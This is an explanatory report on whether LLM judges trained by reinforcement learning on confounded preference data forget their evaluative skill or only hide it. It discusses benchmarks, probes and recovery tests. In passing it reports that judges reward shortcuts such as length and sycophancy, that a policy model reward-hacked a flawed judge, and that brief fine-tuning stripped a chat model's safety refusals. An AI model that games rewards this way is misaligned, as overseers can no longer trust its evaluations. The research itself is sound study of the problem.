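# Do judge models trained by reinforcement learning on confounded preference data lose their general ability to evaluate, and is that loss catastrophic forgetting?

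## How judges are trained by reinforcement learning, and what makes preference data confounded

A judge is a language model that scores an answer written by another model, or picks the better of two. Developers use judges to compare systems, choose the best of several answers, and supply the reward for training other models. People can do this too, but they are slower and more expensive, so models now do much of the routine evaluation.

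Many language models can judge answers fairly well without being trained to. Developers then improve them with preference data, which records which answer a person or an automatic check marked as better. Since 2025, many developers have used reinforcement learning for this. The model writes its own verdicts, and training makes it more likely to produce verdicts that match the recorded preferences.

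Preference data is confounded when the recorded choices follow something other than quality. If annotators tended to choose longer answers, a judge can agree with them by preferring length, whether or not the longer answer is right. Training on such data may or may not cause catastrophic forgetting, which is a large loss of earlier skill caused by training on something new. The model's earlier judging ability could also survive unused, or stay in use but be outweighed by a stronger cue. No single published study appears to test all of this on a judge trained by reinforcement learning, so an answer has to draw on experiments that each cover part of the question.

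### Preference pairs and scalar reward models

Judges are trained on preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, two answers, and a label marking which answer is preferred. The label may come from a human reader or from a program that compares each final answer with an answer key.

The simplest judge to train on such pairs is the scalar reward model. It is an existing language model with a small added output layer that turns the model's internal state at the end of an answer into one number, the score r. It writes no reasoning. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which presents a human preference dataset, describes reward models of this type built on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

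Training needs a rule that connects scores to labels, and the usual one is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. The Bradley-Terry loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the answer labeled as preferred. The loss is about 0.31 if that answer leads by 1 and about 1.31 if it trails by 1. Training adjusts the network to reduce the loss, and the pairs that the model ranks wrongly have the most influence on the adjustment.

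The formula uses only the gap between the two scores. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* that adding any quantity that depends only on the prompt to both scores leaves the fit unchanged. The loss also doesn't depend on the reason for the gap, so a model that scores an answer higher because it is correct gets the same loss as one that scores it higher by the same amount because it is long.

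This is supervised training, since the loss is computed directly on recorded pairs, without sampling from the model. Training can be short. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a single pass over the data worked best for the 72-billion-parameter reward model.

### Generative judges and one step of reinforcement learning

A generative judge writes its verdict as text, usually after some reasoning. *Think-J* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the appeal of reasoning first with a prompt that asks for 9.01, 9.9 and 9.11 in descending order. One answer gives only the numbers, in the correct order, and the other puts 9.11 first but opens with "The answer is". In this example, a judge that comments only briefly picks the better-formatted answer, while a judge that reasons first states that 9.9 is larger than 9.11 and picks the correct one.

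Preference data records which response won but rarely includes such reasoning. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce given texts, so the reasoning must first be written, usually by a stronger model. Reinforcement learning doesn't require this, because the judge generates its own reasoning and only its final verdict is checked against the label. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) note in *J4R* that judging suits reinforcement learning well, since a comparison has only two possible outcomes and a program can check either against the label.

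The most common algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical problems. For a judge, one step goes like this. The trainer takes a preference pair and has the current model judge it several times, with enough randomness that the verdicts can differ. Each verdict that matches the label gets reward 1 and each other verdict gets 0. The trainer then converts each reward into an advantage, which expresses how much better the verdict did than the rest of its group:

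advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Finally the trainer updates the network so that verdicts with a positive advantage become more probable and verdicts with a negative advantage less so.

If the model judges one pair eight times and six verdicts match the label, the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is √(0.75 × 0.25) ≈ 0.433. Each matching verdict gets an advantage of 0.25 / 0.433 ≈ +0.58, and each of the other two gets −0.75 / 0.433 ≈ −1.73. The eight advantages sum to zero. If all eight verdicts match the label, or none do, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the pair.

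Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that with right-or-wrong rewards, the update from one group points from the average wrong output towards the average right one, scaled by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The scale is therefore largest when half the outputs are right, and a unanimous group, whose outputs are all right or all wrong, produces no update. If a single output matches the label with probability p, a group of G outputs is unanimous with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. On a set of 215,608 mathematics problems with known success rates, they calculate that 44% of groups of eight would produce no update.

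Two further properties of the algorithm affect how a judge learns shortcuts. First, a rare success gets a large advantage. If only one of eight verdicts matches the label, its advantage is about +2.65, while the others get about −0.38 each. Second, GRPO in this form gives every token of a verdict the same advantage, including the reasoning. The judge therefore gets the same credit for finding an arithmetic error as for merely praising the longer answer's thoroughness, if both verdicts choose the answer that the label marks as better.

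Two mechanisms limit how far a training step can move the model. Clipping removes the incentive to move a token's probability beyond a set range, typically 20% either side of its value at sampling time. Some training runs add a penalty on the KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model's output probabilities have moved from the starting model's. This divergence also matters for forgetting. The penalty's weight varies a good deal. *J1* (2025) describes a judge whose 8-billion-parameter version did best with a weight of 0.01, while the 70-billion version had a weight of zero so that it would explore more.

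### Three training recipes

Think-J, developed at Alibaba, begins with a short supervised phase. Huang and colleagues filtered 10,000 preference pairs down to 707 that were accurate, varied and hard for existing judges, had DeepSeek-R1 write out the reasoning, and fine-tuned the model on the result. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on human preference data, either HelpSteer2-Preference or HH-RLHF. The reward is 1 for a verdict that matches the label, minus 0.5 for bad formatting. An optional term rewards the judge for accurately estimating the strength of the preference on a scale from 1 to 3. With HelpSteer2-Preference, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on RewardBench, a standard test of judges, rose from 77.4% to 85.3%.

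In an appendix, the preprint *Think-J* (2025) also describes an unsuccessful reward that depended on the gap between two numerical scores. The judge learned to give extreme scores such as 0 and 100, and its accuracy was 82.0%, compared with 85.3% for the simpler reward. Both runs used the same preference labels, so the reward formula was at fault, but the result shows how readily this kind of training produces whatever behavior raises the reward.

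J4R, from Salesforce, takes its labels from answer keys. Xu, Zhou and colleagues sampled 20 outputs from each of several models on MATH, a set of competition problems, and ReClor, a test of logical reading. They paired correct outputs with incorrect ones to get about 10,000 pairs. A verdict that matches the label earns 1, correct formatting adds 0.5, and incorrect formatting subtracts 0.5. They were mainly concerned with a different shortcut, judging by the order in which the two answers appear. They sampled 32 verdicts per pair, 16 for each order, and computed each verdict's advantage twice, once against all 32 and once against the 16 for the same order, then added the two. On JudgeBench, where a pair counted as solved only if the judge was right in both orders, accuracy rose from 49.1% to 56.9%. Ordinary GRPO on the same data, with the winning answer placed first half the time, reached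 52.0%.

*Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces TIR-Judge, which can write and run Python code before it decides. This helps when a prompt demands, for example, forty occurrences of the letter O. The roughly 26,000 preference examples used for training mix human labels on helpfulness, safety and coding with synthetic pairs that a program can check. A correct verdict receives a reward of 1 if its formatting and tool use are in order and 0.1 if they are not, while a wrong verdict receives 0. Training uses DAPO, a variant of GRPO that discards pairs on which the sampled verdicts are all right or all wrong. It raised an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on the correctness part of the PPE benchmark from 65.5% to 75.7%, without any reasoning copied from a stronger model.

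J4R, Think-J and TIR-Judge all use a learning rate of 0.000001 for reinforcement learning, with KL weights of 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.01 respectively. For confounding, the source of the labels matters more than any of these settings. J4R's labels come from an answer key, which never ranks a long wrong answer above a short right one, so length can predict the label only if it happens to correlate with correctness. Think-J and much of TIR-Judge rely on human labels, which can favor a long answer even when it is wrong.

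### What makes preference data confounded

A prompt might ask for 17 × 24. One answer is just 408, which is right. The other is a paragraph of working that gets 398 because of a mistake in the last addition. If the labels are meant to record correctness, then correctness is the intended criterion. Length has no bearing on whether the product is right, so it is a shortcut if it predicts the label in the training data.

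*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh et al., 2025) makes the same distinction between causal attributes of an answer, such as factuality and relevance, and spurious ones, such as length and formatting. It assumes that an answer's true quality depends only on the causal attributes. The spurious ones are numerous and often unknown, and their correlation with the label may change when different people do the labelling. Standard training does not force a reward model to distinguish between the two kinds.

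In causal inference, a confounder in preference data is a variable that influences both which responses are compared and which one is preferred. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask specialised questions, receive answers full of jargon, and also like jargon more than other users do. Researchers who study judges often use the term more broadly, and call preference data confounded if a shortcut and the intended criterion vary together or if the label follows the shortcut.

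That definition covers situations that affect a judge very differently. The table gives the share of training pairs on which each of three fixed rules would match the label, with length as the shortcut. The figures follow from the definitions, assuming nine wrong answers in ten for the opposed case.

| Training data | Pick the correct answer | Pick the longer answer | Pick the incorrect answer |
|---|---|---|---|
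| Aligned: the longer answer is also the correct one | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Unrelated: the label follows length, and correctness has no connection with either | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Opposed: the label follows length, and the longer answer is wrong in 9 pairs of 10 | 10% | 100% | 90% |

With aligned data, training does not push a judge away from correctness. If the judge reliably finds the right answer, the verdicts in each group agree, the advantages are zero, and training barely changes it. On pairs it finds hard, the verdicts split, and a verdict based on length is at least as likely to earn the reward as one based on checking the working, because length always predicts the right answer on these pairs. Testing the judge on new pairs of the same kind cannot show which habit it learned. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar make the general point that when two features correlate perfectly, no analysis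 of the data can separate their effects, and when they correlate strongly, separating them takes a great deal of data.

When the labels favor the longer answer and length is unrelated to correctness, training pushes a competent judge toward preferring longer answers. Judging by correctness contradicts half the labels, while judging by length contradicts none. The training signal comes mostly from pairs in which the longer answer is wrong, because the judge's verdicts already match the labels on the other pairs. When the judge occasionally picks the longer, wrong answer, that verdict receives a large positive advantage.

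Opposed data turns that into a steady push against correct verdicts, but only if the judge sometimes picks the wrong answer, so that the algorithm has wrong verdicts to reinforce. If the judge picks the correct answer 95% of the time on a pair whose label favours the wrong one, then by Bay and Yearick's formula about two-thirds of groups of eight verdicts are unanimous and contribute nothing to training. The remaining third contain at least one verdict for the wrong answer, and the update makes such verdicts more common, so later groups split more often.

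With opposed data, it is also unclear what the judge has learned, because it could match every label by preferring longer answers, or nine in ten by preferring incorrect ones. The two preferences would look much alike during training, but a judge that picks answers because they are incorrect must still be able to recognise incorrect answers.

### Shortcuts in real preference data

Real data is less tidy than these cases. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) measured five features that might serve as shortcuts: length, list-like structure, jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. They examined 2,500 pairs from the Skywork collection, which was used to train several well-known open reward models. When only one of the two answers had a list-like structure, annotators had chosen that answer 65.5% of the time. When only one contained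 jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time.

To test how models respond to such features, they built pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature. A language model rewrote an answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote it again to remove the exaggeration, so that both versions showed traces of rewriting. They used 100 prompts for each feature, and three people judged each pair. Four scalar reward models trained on the Skywork data and three proprietary chat models then judged the same pairs.

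The models favoured the exaggerated version in more than 60% of cases, including 89.5% for structure and 60.1% for length. They disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs overall. Among the reward models, disagreement passed 50% for vagueness and jargon. On sycophancy, the chat models preferred the flattering answer roughly 75 to 85% of the time, against about 50% for people. Averaged over the five features, the presence of a feature correlated negatively with human choices on these pairs (−0.12) and positively with the choices of a reward model (+0.36).

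Structure had the largest reported skew in the training data, yet the reward models disagreed with people least on it, in only about 15% of pairs, because people liked the lists too. A skew in the labels is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut by itself, since it may reflect a preference that the labels should record. Jargon is more concerning because the reward models had a preference that people did not share, even though the skew in the training sample was only a few points.

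Correlations like these cannot prove that the training data caused the preference, but Bharadwaj and colleagues also fine-tuned the reward models on extra pairs in which the losing answer carried the exaggerated feature. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between model and human rates of preference for the exaggerated version fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Disagreement dropped by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and only 3.4 for length, and it rose somewhat for structure and sycophancy. Average RewardBench accuracy stayed about the same. The prompts were single-turn and in English, and the exaggerations were synthetic, so the exact rates may not carry over to ordinary use. The experiment also used scalar reward models under supervised training, and a generative judge under reinforcement learning could respond differently to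 the same pairs.

The Qwen model behind the smaller Think-J judge scored 77.4% on RewardBench, which covers chat, safety and reasoning tasks, before Think-J's developers trained it on any preference pairs. It therefore already had some general evaluative capability, meaning accuracy at judging across tasks and criteria that a judge was not trained on. If ten thousand preference pairs then reward the model for choosing the longer answer, its verdicts may well come to follow length. This report asks what happens to that capability in such a case.

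## What it means for a judge to lose a skill: erased, hidden or outweighed

After training on confounded data, a judge that used to catch arithmetic errors may start picking the longer answer instead. Its old skill may be gone, present but unused, or still in use but outweighed by a preference for length. All three lower the judge's accuracy on the same pairs, but each needs a different fix.

### Measuring general evaluative capability

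Nobody can test a judge on every task and criterion outside its training data, so researchers measure general evaluative capability with benchmarks that cover several kinds of task and have a known best answer for each item. Three matter most here, and they differ in how well a judge can score by considering only style.

The broadest benchmark is *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025). It has 1,865 prompts in six domains: factuality, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, following precise instructions such as avoiding the letter u, and "ties", where several answers are equally good. Outside the ties, the judge has to find the one good answer among four, so guessing scores 25%. The best model in the original tests averaged 84.1%, but only 66.3% on precise instructions. The overall score is a plain average of the six domains, so a judge could lose 30 points in mathematics and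 drop by only 5 overall. Detecting forgetting therefore requires checking each domain separately. Scores also depend on the format. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports about 90% for many recent judges, but it splits each item into pairs, which raises the score for guessing to 50%.

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) separates substance from style. For each of 1,327 prompts on chat, safety, mathematics and code, it has a right answer and a wrong one, each in three versions: concise, detailed plain text, and detailed text with Markdown formatting. Pairing every right version with every wrong one gives nine comparisons. The styles match in three, the right answer is more elaborate in three, and the wrong answer is more elaborate in three.

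If the shortcut is a preference for long, formatted answers, this design provides three tests of it. In the confounded test, the right answer is more elaborate, so the shortcut leads to the right verdict. In the balanced test, the answers match in style, so the shortcut can't distinguish them. In the reversed test, the wrong answer is more elaborate, so the shortcut favors it. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, the scalar reward model with the highest average in the original evaluation, scored 89.0% on the confounded test, 74.7% on the balanced test and 46.6% on the reversed test. On the reversed mathematics pairs it scored 28.4%, far worse than guessing.

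Under the Bradley-Terry formula, an accuracy of 74.7% corresponds to a lead of about 1.1 for the right answer. The lead grows to 2.1 when the right answer is also the more elaborate one, and becomes a deficit of 0.1 when the wrong answer is more elaborate. By this rough estimate, which treats all the pairs as one typical pair, style counts for about as much as correctness. But SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, a chat model, scored 57.5%, 67.6% and 69.4% on the same three groups, so it seems to prefer plain answers. For such a judge, the confounded and reversed tests are swapped.

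*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) leaves less room for style. The researchers had GPT-4o answer hard questions several times, kept the questions it got right only on some attempts, and paired a right answer with a wrong one. This gave 350 pairs: 154 on general knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on coding. A judge sees each pair in both orders and has to pick the right answer both times, so one that guesses at random each time would score 25%. RM-Bench and JudgeBench are both still used, for example in *AdaJudge* (2026), a study of reward models.

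The difference in style strongly affects how forgetting is measured. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) calculated that a classifier that sees only the lengths of the answers reaches 96% on RewardBench 2 and 52% on JudgeBench when predicting the labels. A judge that picks up a preference about length could therefore gain or lose many points on RewardBench 2 without any change in its other skills. On JudgeBench, such a preference would not improve its accuracy, and a strong one would push it towards chance.

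A benchmark also has to come from a different source than the judge's training data. RM-Bench takes its mathematics prompts from MATH, which also supplied many of J4R's training pairs, so a good score there would be weak evidence of J4R's ability on unfamiliar tasks.

### Three ways for a skill to go missing

*When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of catastrophic forgetting to McCloskey and Cohen's 1989 work on neural networks that learn one task after another. Many researchers use the term for any large drop in performance, but Palit and colleagues reserve "catastrophic" for the part of the drop that reflects erosion of what the network stored. A judge that stops using an intact skill therefore shows catastrophic forgetting under the broader definition but not under theirs.

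A skill is erased if the network no longer holds the information or computation it depends on. It is hidden if the network still holds them but the usual prompt no longer activates them. It is outweighed if they still affect the verdict but a shortcut affects it more. For a scalar reward model, one can think of the gap between two scores as the sum of a quality part and a shortcut part. When the skill is outweighed, the quality part remains but the shortcut part is larger. When the skill is hidden or erased, the quality part has shrunk to almost zero.

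Telling these states apart requires a recovery test, an attempt to bring the missing skill back. The simplest test for an outweighed skill is to remove the shortcut from the input, for instance by giving the judge two answers of equal length. If accuracy returns, the judge was using the skill all along. Researchers can also retrain only the network's last layer on balanced examples, which changes how much each internal feature counts towards the output without changing the features themselves. This method suits scalar reward models well because their output layer is already separate.

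A hidden skill may return when researchers change the prompt or the method for selecting the model's output words. Neither change alters the weights, so any skill that returns must already have been there. Researchers can also test for the information directly by training a probe, a small classifier, on the network's internal activations without changing the network. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the judge uses it.

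Brief fine-tuning can recover more of a skill than the other methods, but the result is harder to interpret because the fine-tuning may teach the skill again. A similar model that never had the skill should therefore get the same fine-tuning for comparison. If the judge improves much faster than that model, part of the old skill probably survived.

Erasure has no positive test. Researchers infer it when every attempt at recovery fails, so the conclusion is only as good as the attempts.

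### Hidden skills in language models

*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) begins with a puzzling result about safety training in Llama-2-7B-Chat, which resisted every harmful request in a standard test. Training the model on ten examples that gave it a new, fully obedient identity cut its safety score from 100% to zero. Training it on another ten, in which harmful requests were followed by refusals, brought the score back to about 99%. It seems unlikely that ten examples could destroy what some 100,000 had taught and that ten more could rebuild it. But a model that had merely learned to refuse everything would also score 100%, so the result only suggests that the original safety training survived.

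Their main experiment deals with relearning more carefully. They invented 200,000 people with six attributes each, such as a birthday and an employer, and trained a language model from scratch on statements about 100,000 of them. They then taught it to answer questions about those 100,000 people, and later about 20,000 new people. Accuracy on questions about the first 100,000 fell from nearly 100% to around 10% within the first 150 steps of this last stage.

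To find out whether the facts were still there, Zheng and colleagues took copies of the model from different points in training. They fine-tuned each copy for one pass on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. One person's birthday gives no clue to another's, so a model that had lost the facts would have scored close to zero. Copies from the first 150 steps recovered to nearly 100% accuracy. The model from the end of training scored about 20% without this fine-tuning and 96% with it, so only about 4 points of the 80-point drop were a lasting loss. The comparison may understate the recovery, because the recovered answers had to match exactly, while only the first token had to be right for the other figures.

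Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting. In their account, the model keeps the knowledge but loses "task alignment", the ability to apply what it knows to a particular task. The early damage depended heavily on the network's lowest layers. Freezing these layers raised accuracy from 11% to 44%, while the other methods they tried that didn't store old data reached 22% at most.

The same test would be less conclusive for a judge, because judging is a general skill, whereas invented facts are independent of one another. Training on a hundred pairs that reward correct arithmetic could improve how a judge treats arithmetic everywhere, so success on new pairs would not rule out relearning. Comparison with a model that never had the skill is therefore essential for judges.

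Palit and colleagues (October 2026) investigated what hides the facts. They trained a small transformer on two sets of invented people, A and B, with the answers about each set drawn from a different half of the vocabulary. They then trained it only on new people whose answers came from B's half. Recall of A collapsed, partly recovered without further training on A, and then declined slowly.

Their explanation begins with what the facts have in common. The questions all follow the same templates, so a training step on one new fact also moves the network's internal state for every old one. The new answers also lie in one half of the vocabulary, so these pushes point the same way. In a simplified model, each old state moves at a rate of roughly

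−α × (average error signal from the new facts)

where α, between 0 and 1, measures how much the questions share. The parts of the update that are specific to single facts point in many different directions and mostly cancel. All the old states therefore shift together towards the new answers while keeping their positions relative to one another. The facts of A stay distinct from each other, but their answers lose to answers from B's half.

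The recovery comes from normalization, a standard operation that holds the size of the internal state fixed. Because the size is fixed, a large common shift shrinks the part of the state that identifies each individual fact. Shrinking that part helps at first, because the model's individual guesses about the new people are wrong. Once the model has learned the individual facts, the shift interferes, and training reverses it.

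When Palit and colleagues subtracted the common shift from the transformer's output scores, the collapse disappeared, leaving only the slow decline. A higher learning rate made the collapse deeper, but the low point came at nearly the same stage of learning the new facts.

They then trained OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model, on two kinds of new facts. The first kind was about invented names, which give no hint about the facts attached to them. After this training, the model's recall of old facts collapsed and then recovered. The second kind was about real products, which often hint at their manufacturers, since a car is likely to come from a carmaker. After training on these, recall of the old facts never recovered by itself, but removing the single strongest direction from each weight update restored most of it. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect.

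A judge trained on labels determined by length resembles the model trained on real products. Every informative pair changes the judge in the same direction. That change helps it match the labels as long as they follow length, so further training creates no pressure to reverse it. If the comparison holds, the judge's old skill could seem permanently lost but still be recoverable. However, both experiments used supervised training on facts, and neither involved a judge.

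Reinforcement learning can also hide a skill. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) used GRPO to train models to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". A judge gave a reward of 1 for an answer it accepted, 0 for one it rejected, and 0.5 for "I don't know". The 750 training questions included 12 about capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly. The judge rejected 11 of these answers because Yue and Vance had set it to accept only answers that it rated above 98% likely to be correct, not because it considered them wrong.

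After 120 training steps, the model refused to name 98% of the 187 capitals of former states that it had previously got right, none of which appeared in training. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right capital for 94% of those it had refused. This did not change the weights, so the model cannot have relearned the answers. Across all new questions, the model had lost only 1.8 points of accuracy when forced to answer.

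The rejected answers caused the refusals. With a less strict grader, Yue and Vance changed only the verdicts on those 12 training answers, from all accepted to all rejected, and refusals on the new capitals rose from 5% to 90%. This model answers questions and does not judge, but many judges are trained by the same method, and its reward, like confounded labels, was consistently wrong about one kind of case. A judge that must choose between two answers cannot reply "I don't know", so there is no such reply to block. The nearest equivalent to blocking it might be a prompt that makes the judge check each answer's working before it gives a verdict.

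### Overruled features in image classifiers

The clearest early evidence for outweighed skills comes from image classifiers under ordinary supervised training. *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) used Waterbirds, a set of pictures to be classified as landbirds or waterbirds. In 95% of the training pictures, the background matches the type of bird, so a network can do well by relying on the background.

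They measured 73.8% accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. When they replaced the backgrounds in the test pictures with plain gray, accuracy on the worse type of bird was 93.7%, close to the 94.7% of a network trained on balanced pictures. A network trained without any mismatched backgrounds did much worse on the original pictures, at 38.4%, but it too reached 94% on gray. It could tell the birds apart almost as well as the other networks, but the background had outweighed the bird in its predictions on the original pictures.

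Retraining only the last layer on a small balanced set fixes most of the problem. On the standard version of Waterbirds, it raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%, and average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2% because the background no longer helped. On MultiNLI, a language task in which words such as "never" suggest that two sentences contradict each other, worst-group accuracy rose less, from 65.9% to 74.7%.

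Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, applied the same test to training methods designed to protect the worst group. One of these methods reached 90.6% on Waterbirds, against 68.8% for ordinary training. After last-layer retraining, the network trained with that method scored 90% and the ordinarily trained one scored 91.1%. The method had mainly changed how much weight the features received, and had not produced better features.

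Last-layer retraining can fail when a shortcut predicts the label perfectly and the intended feature is much harder to learn. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks from scratch on pictures with two halves, one easy to classify and one harder. When the easy half always predicted the label, the networks scored 0% on pictures in which the halves disagreed. A new last layer could still classify the harder half accurately if it was a handwritten digit or a piece of clothing, but not reliably if it was a photograph of a car or truck. With a correlation of 99% instead of 100%, retraining worked on the photographs too.

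Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023), in *Freeze then Train*, offer a more general account based on noise, meaning random variation in how a feature relates to the label. They analyze a simple two-layer network without nonlinearities. In their model, the lowest training loss comes from giving the intended feature this share of the weight:

share = shortcut noise / (intended noise + shortcut noise)

with both kinds of noise measured as variances. If the shortcut is four times as noisy as the intended feature, the intended feature gets 80% of the weight. If it is the other way round, it gets 20%. A new last layer can amplify a faint feature, but it also amplifies the shortcut's noise, because the two have become mixed.

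Ye and colleagues prove that when the intended feature is less noisy than the shortcut, the error after last-layer retraining approaches a limit no higher than (1 + intended noise / shortcut noise) times the lowest possible error. In the 80% case, that limit is at most 25% above the lowest possible error. When the intended feature is noisier, they prove that the error must stay above the lowest possible, and the gap can become very large. Waterbirds is a favorable case because they put the noise at 0% for the birds and 5% for the backgrounds.

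They also tested networks that already had useful features from pretraining on ImageNet, a large image collection. When the intended feature was noisier than the shortcut, further training left the network with worse features for last-layer retraining than it had at the start. Of the image results, this comes closest to damaging an existing skill. It is also the most worrying one for judges, because when labels follow length regardless of correctness, length predicts them perfectly and the formula gives correctness no weight. However, the formula describes the end point of training, and a short run that starts from a capable judge may stop long before reaching it.

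### What a judge's accuracy leaves out

Accuracy can overstate a judge's skill, because a right verdict may rest on a bad reason. In an example from Lai and colleagues, a user is upset about a presentation that went badly. The judge correctly prefers the kinder of two replies, but cites that reply's bulleted list as the reason. To measure how often this happens, they had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for each label and check whether the judge's reasoning included the same decisive point. They call the share of right verdicts that fail this check spurious correctness.

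Two judges can have nearly the same accuracy but differ widely in how often they give unsound reasons for right verdicts. On HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences, RRM-32B was right on 74.7% of pairs and Qwen3-14B on 74.1%, but the reasons were unsound in 59.0% of RRM-32B's right verdicts and 40.0% of Qwen3-14B's. Lai and colleagues then used each judge to supply rewards for training another model. The model trained with Qwen3-14B improved, while the one trained with RRM-32B got steadily higher rewards but became much worse on independent tests.

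They also trained Qwen3-14B as a judge by reinforcement learning, so this is one of the few results that bear directly on generative judges. The table compares the results when the reward depended only on the verdict with those when it also required sound reasoning.

| Qwen3-14B on HelpSteer3 | Right verdicts | Unsound reasons among right verdicts | Right verdicts with sound reasons, as a share of all pairs |
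|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 74.1% | 40.0% | 44.5% |
| After training on verdicts only | 75.5% | 46.9% | 40.1% |
| After training on verdicts and reasons | 76.3% | 29.2% | 54.0% |

Training on verdicts alone made the larger judge slightly more accurate but its reasons less sound. This also happened on RewardBench 2, where its accuracy rose from 87.9% to 88.1% and its share of unsound reasons rose from 20.1% to 29.0%, so accuracy alone would have shown an improvement. An 8-billion-parameter judge changed much less, and on HelpSteer3 its share of unsound reasons fell slightly, from 45.8% to 44.6%. The labels were ordinary preference data that nobody had deliberately confounded, yet the larger judge changed in the way one would fear if it had learned a shortcut.

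These rates depend on what one model, Gemini 3 Pro, identified as the decisive reason. It wrote the references and did the checking, and it also had the lowest rates when Lai and colleagues tested it as a judge. A written explanation also may not match what produced the verdict, so a judge that writes about formatting could still be able to find errors.

Accuracy can also understate how much information a judge has about which answer is better. Mukherjee and Sitaram tested 50 open-weight generative judges on the adversarial part of LLMBar, which is in effect a reversed test because the answer that looks better is the worse one. The median judge reached 89% on the easy part of the benchmark, but on the adversarial part the judges agreed with the human labels on only 45.6% of pairs, even after averaging over both answer orders. A probe on the judges' internal activations reached 84.6%.

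Much of that gain could come from length, because always picking the shorter answer scores 79.9% on these pairs. Mukherjee and Sitaram therefore removed the statistical influence of nine surface features, including length and position, before training the probe. The probe still scored 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for a control with shuffled labels, and it beat its control for all 50 judges. On JudgeBench, which tests hard questions of correctness, the probe scored 54.8% and the averaged verdict 54.5%, so the probe extracted almost no information beyond what was in the verdicts.

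Another of their experiments is evidence against the idea that length simply outweighs the judges' assessment of quality. They found a direction in the activations that carries the length preference and removed it. The measured bias fell from 0.41 to −0.11, a slight overcorrection, but agreement with the human labels did not change. If length had been overriding a working signal about quality, removing the length preference should have improved the verdicts. The useful information seems closer to hidden than to outweighed, at least in these judges. Mukherjee and Sitaram show that a probe can read the information and that changing the activations can alter a verdict, but they leave open whether a judge uses that particular information when it decides.

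They also fine-tuned a 24-billion-parameter judge on 3,349 human labels, using supervised training with standard settings. Its accuracy on a set of safety comparisons fell from 71.6% to 56.9%. A probe scored 70.7% on the same set, but it used the original judge's activations, so it cannot show whether the fine-tuned judge still had the skill of judging these comparisons.

### Four results that identify the state of a skill

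A confounded test, a balanced test, a reversed test and a recovery test can together show whether a skill is erased, hidden or outweighed. The table below gives the results for a judge that picked the correct answer 75% of the time before training and then learned a strong preference for longer answers. The percentages follow from the Bradley-Terry formula if being correct adds 1.1 to an answer's score, wherever correctness still counts, and being longer adds 3.

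The balanced test uses pairs of responses that are equal in length. If the lengths differed at random, the judge's shortcut would pick the better response in only half the pairs. A judge with an outweighed skill would then score about 56% and look almost the same as a judge that had lost the skill.

All three damaged judges do better than the original on the confounded test, so a developer who tested only on data like the training data would conclude that the training had worked. The balanced test identifies the outweighed skill, but only the recovery test distinguishes a hidden skill from an erased one. Real judges may also fall between the rows. If a judge's balanced score fell from 75% to 60% and recovery raised it to 70%, about two-thirds of the loss was hidden, and the rest might be erased.

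| State of the skill | Confounded test | Balanced test | Reversed test | Recovery test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact, with no shortcut | 75% | 75% | 75% | There is nothing to recover |
| Outweighed | 98% | 75% | 13% | Retraining the last layer on balanced pairs brings the reversed score back towards 75% |
| Hidden | 95% | 50% | 5% | A new prompt, a probe or brief fine-tuning brings the balanced score back towards 75%, well ahead of a comparison model that never had the skill |
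| Erased | 95% | 50% | 5% | The balanced score stays near 50%, or rises no faster than the comparison model's |

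## How reinforcement learning on a shortcut changes a judge's existing skill

Suppose a judge already picks the better answer most of the time, and its developers then reward it for picking the longer one. Training can weaken the judge's existing skill, or leave it intact but outweighed by a preference for length. A model with only two adjustable numbers can produce both outcomes. Experiments on classifiers and problem-solving models give some idea of how far to trust this simple model, though none of them involved training a judge.

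### A judge with two weights

Imagine a judge that knows only two facts about a pair of answers, A and B. The first, q, is +1 if quality favors A and −1 if it favors B. The second, l, is the same for length. The judge combines them using two weights:

log-odds of choosing A = a·q + b·l

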